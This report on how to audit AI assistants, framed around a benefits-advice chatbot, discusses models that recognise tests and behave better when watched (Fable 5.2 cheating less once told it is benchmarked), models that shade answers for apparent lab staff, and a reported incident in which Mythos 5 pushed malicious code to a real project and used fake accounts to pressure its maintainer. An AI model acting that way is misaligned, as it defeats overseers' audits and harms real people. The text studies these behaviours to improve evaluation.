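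Whether a model notices that it is being tested matters for a certificate only if noticing changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this by taking a task that tempts models to cheat and adding a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one deliberately obvious trap, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it directly compares the same task with and without the sentence.

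Models can also change their answers depending on who seems to be asking. Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing the apparent identity of the user. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, but newer ones do not, which makes the adaptation harder to spot.

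### When the model thinks the people are not real

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a test while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was assessing its hacking skills. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were switched off. Its task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

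Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the task in simulation for AISI. The model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. But it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so a mistaken belief that nobody was real is unlikely to explain all the attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

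Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays and also wrote more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the drop in attacks. The two explanations have very different consequences for deployment, and counting attacks in a recognisable test cannot show which is correct.

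Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The benefits auditor should likewise count a wrong answer as a failure, even if the model wrote beforehand that no real claimant would read it.

### Why more runs do not help

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but a model that behaves differently in tests shifts every run in the same direction. Suppose it fails a proportion *r* of questions that it takes for tests and a proportion *u* of the others. If it takes a share *a* of the auditor's questions and a share *b* of real questions for tests, then

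$$\text{expected audit result} - \text{failure rate in use} = (a-b)(r-u)$$

This formula does not include the number of runs. For example, suppose the benefits assistant fails 1% of the questions it classifies as tests and 5% of the others, and it classifies 99% of audit runs and 5% of real conversations as tests. The audit would measure a failure rate of about 1.0%, but the rate for claimants would be 4.8%.

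The typical upper bound would be about 1.4% with 4,000 runs and about 1.1% with 40,000. The second bound looks more precise but is further from the true rate. Auditors also can't know in advance whether an audit will overstate or understate that rate. Fable 5.2 cheated less when told about the benchmark, but another model might take less care with questions if it believes nobody will act on its answers.

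The auditor can make the questions more realistic by using claimants' own wording, spelling mistakes and irrelevant details, and by sending them through the public website. The auditor can also add a sentence to a random half of the runs saying that the question is a test. With 2,000 runs in each half and a failure rate of about 3%, the auditor would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 1.5 percentage points or more. A large difference would show that the model reacts to tests, but a small one would not rule this out, because other signs of a test may have affected its answers in both halves.

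### Tests built from real conversations

The obvious way to make a test look like real use is to build it from real use. Williams and colleagues call their version deployment simulation:

1. Draw conversations at random from recent use of the current model, and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Let the new model write the next answer.
4. Count the faults with a fixed grader, and publish the rate as a forecast.
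5. After release, apply the same grader to live conversations and compare.

One study analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 types of fault, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. GPT-5.2 took replayed conversations for tests no more often than real ones.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of disallowed content changed by at least half. OpenAI's usual test, a collection of prompts that had caused trouble before, was correct in 7 of them.

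The predicted rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat a guess that nothing would change on only 11 of the 20 faults, and it was no better on average. Its worst error was on calculator hacking, which it predicted in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, while the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. The researchers trace most of the large errors to technical differences between their simulation and the live service. They calculate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. These errors again show how much the system around a model can affect the results, even when the questions are exactly right.

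An assistant that uses tools is harder to simulate, because a search or a database may no longer return what it returned during the original conversation. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools in 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. When another model was asked to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a record of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. OpenAI has since used the method on internal coding traffic for GPT-6 Astra. The benefits agency's task is easier because it can save the payment rates that the assistant looked up on the day.

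Outside auditors rarely have access to recent private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the one with the lower rate of a given fault about 64% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for certification. OpenAI also expects that chats people chose to share may not represent more sensitive uses. This matters for benefits enquiries, which often include details of health problems and debts.

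All of this evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its own models, and other companies' results might differ. But unlike in ordinary audits, the developer states a rate before release, and anyone with access to the live data can check it afterwards.

### Sampling live answers

The most direct way to find out how often claimants get bad advice is to have people mark a random sample of the answers claimants received. These answers come from the deployed system responding to real questions, and the model has no special cue that anyone will mark them. The sample has to be random. Complaints help find faults, but they don't show how common a fault is, because a claimant who is given a wrong deadline usually doesn't know it's wrong.

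The precision of the estimate depends on the number of answers reviewed and hardly at all on their share of the traffic. Paul and Nandy criticise the advisory chatbot's operator for checking only 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, or 0.4%, which they call far too few to detect a "5% quality deviation". If the phrase means that 5% of answers are wrong, 50 is nearly enough, since a reviewer needs 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it means a relative rise of 5% in the failure rate, from 3.2% to 3.36%, a reviewer needs about 75,000 answers to detect it.

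The table shows how long it would take to notice a sudden rise in the failure rate from a known 3% by checking 50 answers a day. It assumes a 5% risk of a false alarm and about an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

| New failure rate | Answers to review | Days at 50 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | about 2,100 | 42 |
| 5% | about 580 | 12 |
| 7% | about 180 | 4 |

Those figures are for a single test at the end of the period. An agency that checks the total every day needs one of the sequential methods to limit false alarms.

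Companies can search much more traffic with AI judges. OpenAI uses them to review live conversations and finds that its models are about twice as likely to break its behaviour rules in conversations where the user's mood worsens. Reviewers find more faults per hour if they start with these conversations. This cannot replace the random sample, because the judges make mistakes and a claimant may be happy with a wrong answer.

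Privacy limits what anyone may review. For its deployment simulations, OpenAI automatically removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data. The published study also excluded temporary chats, business customers and conversations with attached files. People who opt out may well ask about different things. If 30% of claimants opt out and the assistant fails at most 2% of the time for the rest, the agency can guarantee only that the overall failure rate is at most 0.7 × 2% + 30%, or 31.4%, because the assistant could fail everyone who opted out. Removing details can also make an answer impossible to mark, because whether a claimant qualifies may depend on her age, income and immigration status. A few trained staff reviewing complete enquiries under strict rules would give a better estimate than a larger group reviewing heavily edited ones.

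The other drawback is delay. If the failure rate of a service with 12,000 enquiries a day jumps from 3.2% to 7.1%, about 1,900 additional people get a wrong answer during four days of monitoring. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors cannot trust tests alone and must sample a model when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that sampling random interactions "doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen."

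Steinhardt's objection is a good reason to keep the fixed list. The auditor can run the 200 questions on a new version before any claimant uses it, and already knows the right answers. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the failure rate cannot come from a change in what people ask. In live traffic, it is hard to tell whether such a change comes from the model or from the questions. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical fault varied more within a single release than from one release to the next, though changes to system prompts may explain part of this.

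A comparison on a fixed list can also be correct despite some of the errors that distort a certificate. If the old and new versions both fail half as often in tests as in real use, the test still correctly shows which is better. The comparison becomes unreliable if the new version is better at recognising tests, as Fable 5.2 seems to be, because it could then look safer than the old version while giving claimants worse advice.
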